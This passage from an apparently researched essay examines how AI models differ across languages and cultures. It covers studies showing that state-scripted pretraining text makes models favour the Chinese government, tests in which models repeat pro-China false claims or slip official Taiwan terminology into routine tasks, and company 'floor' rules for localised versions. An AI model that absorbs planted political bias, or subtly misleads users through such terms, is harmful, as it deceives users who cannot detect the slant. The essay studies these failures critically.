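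GLM-5's rate on these topics rose from 8% in English to 62% in Mandarin, while Qwen 3.5's was about 14% in both. Claude scored the answers, and the models answered each question only once in each language. CEIAS also reached the models through an outside service whose providers may add their own instructions, so users of the companies' own apps may see different rates.

#### Influence through the training text

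A government can influence a model without regulating its developer. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public pretraining dataset, for text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found long matching passages in 1.64% of the documents, and in up to 24% of those that mention particular political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the matching documents.

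The researchers then continued pretraining Llama 2 on scripted news. After only 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on similar subjects had a weaker effect, which suggests that the scripting matters as well as the language and topic.

Commercial models show a pattern that fits this explanation. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that, on questions about China's leaders and institutions, Claude Opus's answer was more favourable in Chinese than in English 88.2% of the time, and GPT-4o's was 84% of the time. Across 37 countries that each have a language spoken mainly there, models also tended to be more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Waight and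 colleagues acknowledge that this last result is only a correlation, and some of the favourable tone may reflect what people in those countries really think.

Adding more local text to align a model to a culture is a problem in some countries, because what people were able to publish differs a great deal from what they believe. Paying community members to write and rate answers avoids part of the problem, but people who fear their government may be careful when rating answers too.

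State control also doesn't make a model culturally Chinese in other respects, since the Chinese models in Haslett and colleagues' study answered moral questions more like Americans. A model that gives the official Chinese answer on Taiwan might therefore give a woman in Shanghai much the same advice about a care home as a woman in Chicago would get.

### Factual questions treated as local values

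A community can reasonably want its own answer to a question of values, such as who should care for an old man, but not to a question of fact, such as whether a document exists. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested five Chinese models on ten false claims that pro-China sources had spread in 2025, including that Taiwan's president holds a mainland Chinese identity card. According to The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models*, the models repeated the claims or failed to correct them 60% of the time.

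NewsGuard found almost no difference between English and Mandarin, whereas CEIAS and Vals AI found large differences between languages. The tests used different models and questions, and ten claims are too few to settle whether language matters. NewsGuard also chose claims that serve Beijing's interests, so the 60% isn't a general error rate.

Culture-specific tuning could create the same problem without government involvement. If developers ask local raters which answer best fits local expectations, some raters will choose a false claim that everyone around them believes. For example, whether old people live longer at home or in care homes is a factual question, even though a family's choice between the two also depends on values. Developers could give raters a checked reference answer for factual questions and ask for their judgment only on the rest.

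That separation is harder when a choice of words contains a claim. Ozerov reports that in some routine tasks, models, including OpenAI's most recent image model, inserted official Chinese terms that imply that Taiwan is part of China. A user who only asked for help with a document or a picture could easily miss this.

### More versions to test and less common ground

Each local version of a model needs its own safety tests. The Oversight Board's test used seven prompts for each of four targets in each of ten places and ran each prompt five times, which produced 1,400 answers per model. A company with 20 local versions would need 28,000 answers, or 56,000 if it tested each version in both English and the local language. Generating the answers costs little, but people who know the local language and politics would have to check a sample of the grades.

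Having more versions of a model doesn't by itself make the average user less safe. Suppose any model, local or global, has a 2% chance of a serious fault that the tests miss. If 50 local versions each serve an equal share of users and the faults are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one version has such a fault. But each fault reaches only 2% of users, so the expected share of users affected is 2%, the same as with a single global model, where a fault is less likely but reaches everybody. Local versions become more dangerous on average if the company spreads the same testing budget over all of them and misses more faults in each.

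There is little evidence on how often local tuning makes a model less safe, and the findings are mixed. In the experiment by Aakanksha and colleagues, training on local harms also reduced harmful answers to global prompts. But Sarvam-M did much worse on Indian etiquette than the Mistral model it came from, so adaptation can damage even the abilities it should improve. Neither result shows what happens when a company maintains dozens of versions for years.

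Direct evidence on common ground seems even scarcer. The China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence* warns of "fragmentation of the information space" as a consequence of exporting China's information controls, but doesn't measure it. People who speak different languages already read different newspapers, so local models wouldn't be dividing a public that had always shared its sources. To test the worry, researchers could randomly assign people in two countries to use either a shared model or their own country's model for several months, then measure how well people in each country understand the views of those in the other.

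### The opposite risk

A single generic model could instead make people more alike. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about topics connected to their cultures, with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions improved Americans' efficiency more than Indians' and led Indians to adopt more Western writing styles.

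Switching to a regional model may not solve this, since Sarvam-M had at most a small advantage over GPT-4o in a similar experiment in *Fluent but Foreign*. Competition may not solve it either, because users may like the uniform answers, as Wu and Piper's readers did.

These experiments measured short texts, and it's unclear how far changes in style lead to changes in values. Still, in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, the company warns that nudging Claude's many users towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society, and asks Claude to avoid encouraging "a homogenization of views".

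Homogenisation and fragmentation can occur together. A single generic model can give every family the same kind of advice, yet help a protester in London but not one in Bangkok. Many separate models can also be similar, because regional developers often start from the same few base models. The number of models is therefore a poor measure of either risk.

### A common floor with local range above it

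The usual compromise is to keep some rules the same everywhere and let communities adapt the rest. Leibo and colleagues' tree of models works this way, and many universalists could accept the compromise. OpenAI has described in the most detail how this would work in a product.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how its models should behave, contains "red-line principles" for every deployment. These rule out, among other things, using the models to persecute or manipulate people, conduct mass surveillance or erode participation in civic processes. For its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, OpenAI also promises that localisation may override only the lowest level of rules, the "guidelines", except where a law requires more.

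OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) says that localisation can change the language or tone of an answer, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law forces ChatGPT to leave something out, the answer must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. OpenAI was then testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows local curricula and teaching methods.

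The United Arab Emirates is a harder case than Estonia. On the day OpenAI published that statement, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* on a version for the Emirati government. Someone who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The details weren't final, and OpenAI planned to keep offering its global version in the country, with restrictions where Emirati law requires them.

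The UAE project shows two gaps in the compromise. First, the exception for legal compliance matters most in the countries that restrict speech most, and telling users that something is missing doesn't give them the missing information. Second, the promise about facts covers only OpenAI's own consumer products. OpenAI encourages developers and organisations that use its models to follow the same principles but doesn't require it. A chatbot for government officials might therefore be bound only by the red lines, and OpenAI would have to decide whether repeating a monarchy's political line counts as "manipulation" under its own rule.

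Anthropic's constitution draws a similar line between withholding information and deceiving. Businesses that build on Claude, including local ones, may have it decline certain questions or stick to certain tasks, but they may not have it give users false information that could deceive them. For harder conflicts, Claude should weigh many values, which the document lists "in no particular order", including political freedom, legitimate authority, personal autonomy and the protection of vulnerable groups.

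Judgment of this kind can suit an unusual case better than a fixed rule, but outsiders can't easily predict the result. The Oversight Board tested Claude models that predate the January 2026 constitution, so current models may not show the same uneven refusals. A company could check its floor by making the same request about many countries, in many languages and under different local instructions, and then publish the differences.

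In the care-home example, a floor would not override the family's values. An Indian model could start by assuming that the father stays with his children. But it would still have to answer truthfully if the woman asked what care homes are like, and it couldn't falsely claim that the law required her to take him in.

### Who would set the floor

The companies currently write these rules themselves, even though they are wary of the role. OpenAI writes that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if its models judged every instruction by the company's view of what is good for society. Yet somebody at OpenAI still had to choose the red lines. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Such discussions can reveal objections the company hadn't considered, but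 they don't give the groups a vote on the rules.

The best-known attempt to give the public a say in a model's principles is *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Huang, Siddarth and colleagues. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. The researchers favoured principles with support across opinion groups, then trained one model on these and another on Anthropic's own principles. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in nine categories and did about as well on language and maths. So ordinary people can write rules that produce a good model. But the participants all came from one country, and their vote didn't bind Anthropic.

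Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset contains almost 200,000 comparisons from five countries, including India and Italy. The researchers had a model write candidate answers that expressed different values, so raters could choose a view that chatbots seldom offer. This gives people a say over actual answers instead of abstract principles. The dataset doesn't settle how to combine the choices of Indians and Italians, or which limits no majority should be able to remove. It also includes none of the countries that the Oversight Board classed as restrictive, where such limits would be most contested.

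The voting rule can decide the result. Suppose that five communities of equal size vote on a proposal that every model must help people criticise their head of state. In four of them, 80% are in favour, and in the fifth, 30% are. Overall support is 70%, so a pooled vote adopts the proposal, even though most people in the fifth community reject it. If the proposal needs a majority in every community, it fails, and nobody is guaranteed the protection, including the 30% in the fifth community who want it. If governments voted instead of people, the fifth community's government might well oppose the proposal even if most of its citizens supported it.

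Developers could avoid holding a new vote by adopting existing human rights law, as the Oversight Board does in its decisions. States have negotiated this law over decades, and it protects dissenters as well as majorities. But someone would still have to decide whether a given restriction is justified, as with the flooded district. A company that interprets the law for its own product has an interest in the outcome.

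The Board therefore also wants AI companies to publish how they respond to government demands that affect their models' answers, and to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has shaped an answer. Social media companies already publish some information about government requests. Such reports would reveal deliberate changes, but not a bias that a model had absorbed from state-scripted news. Finding such a bias requires outside tests in the languages people use.
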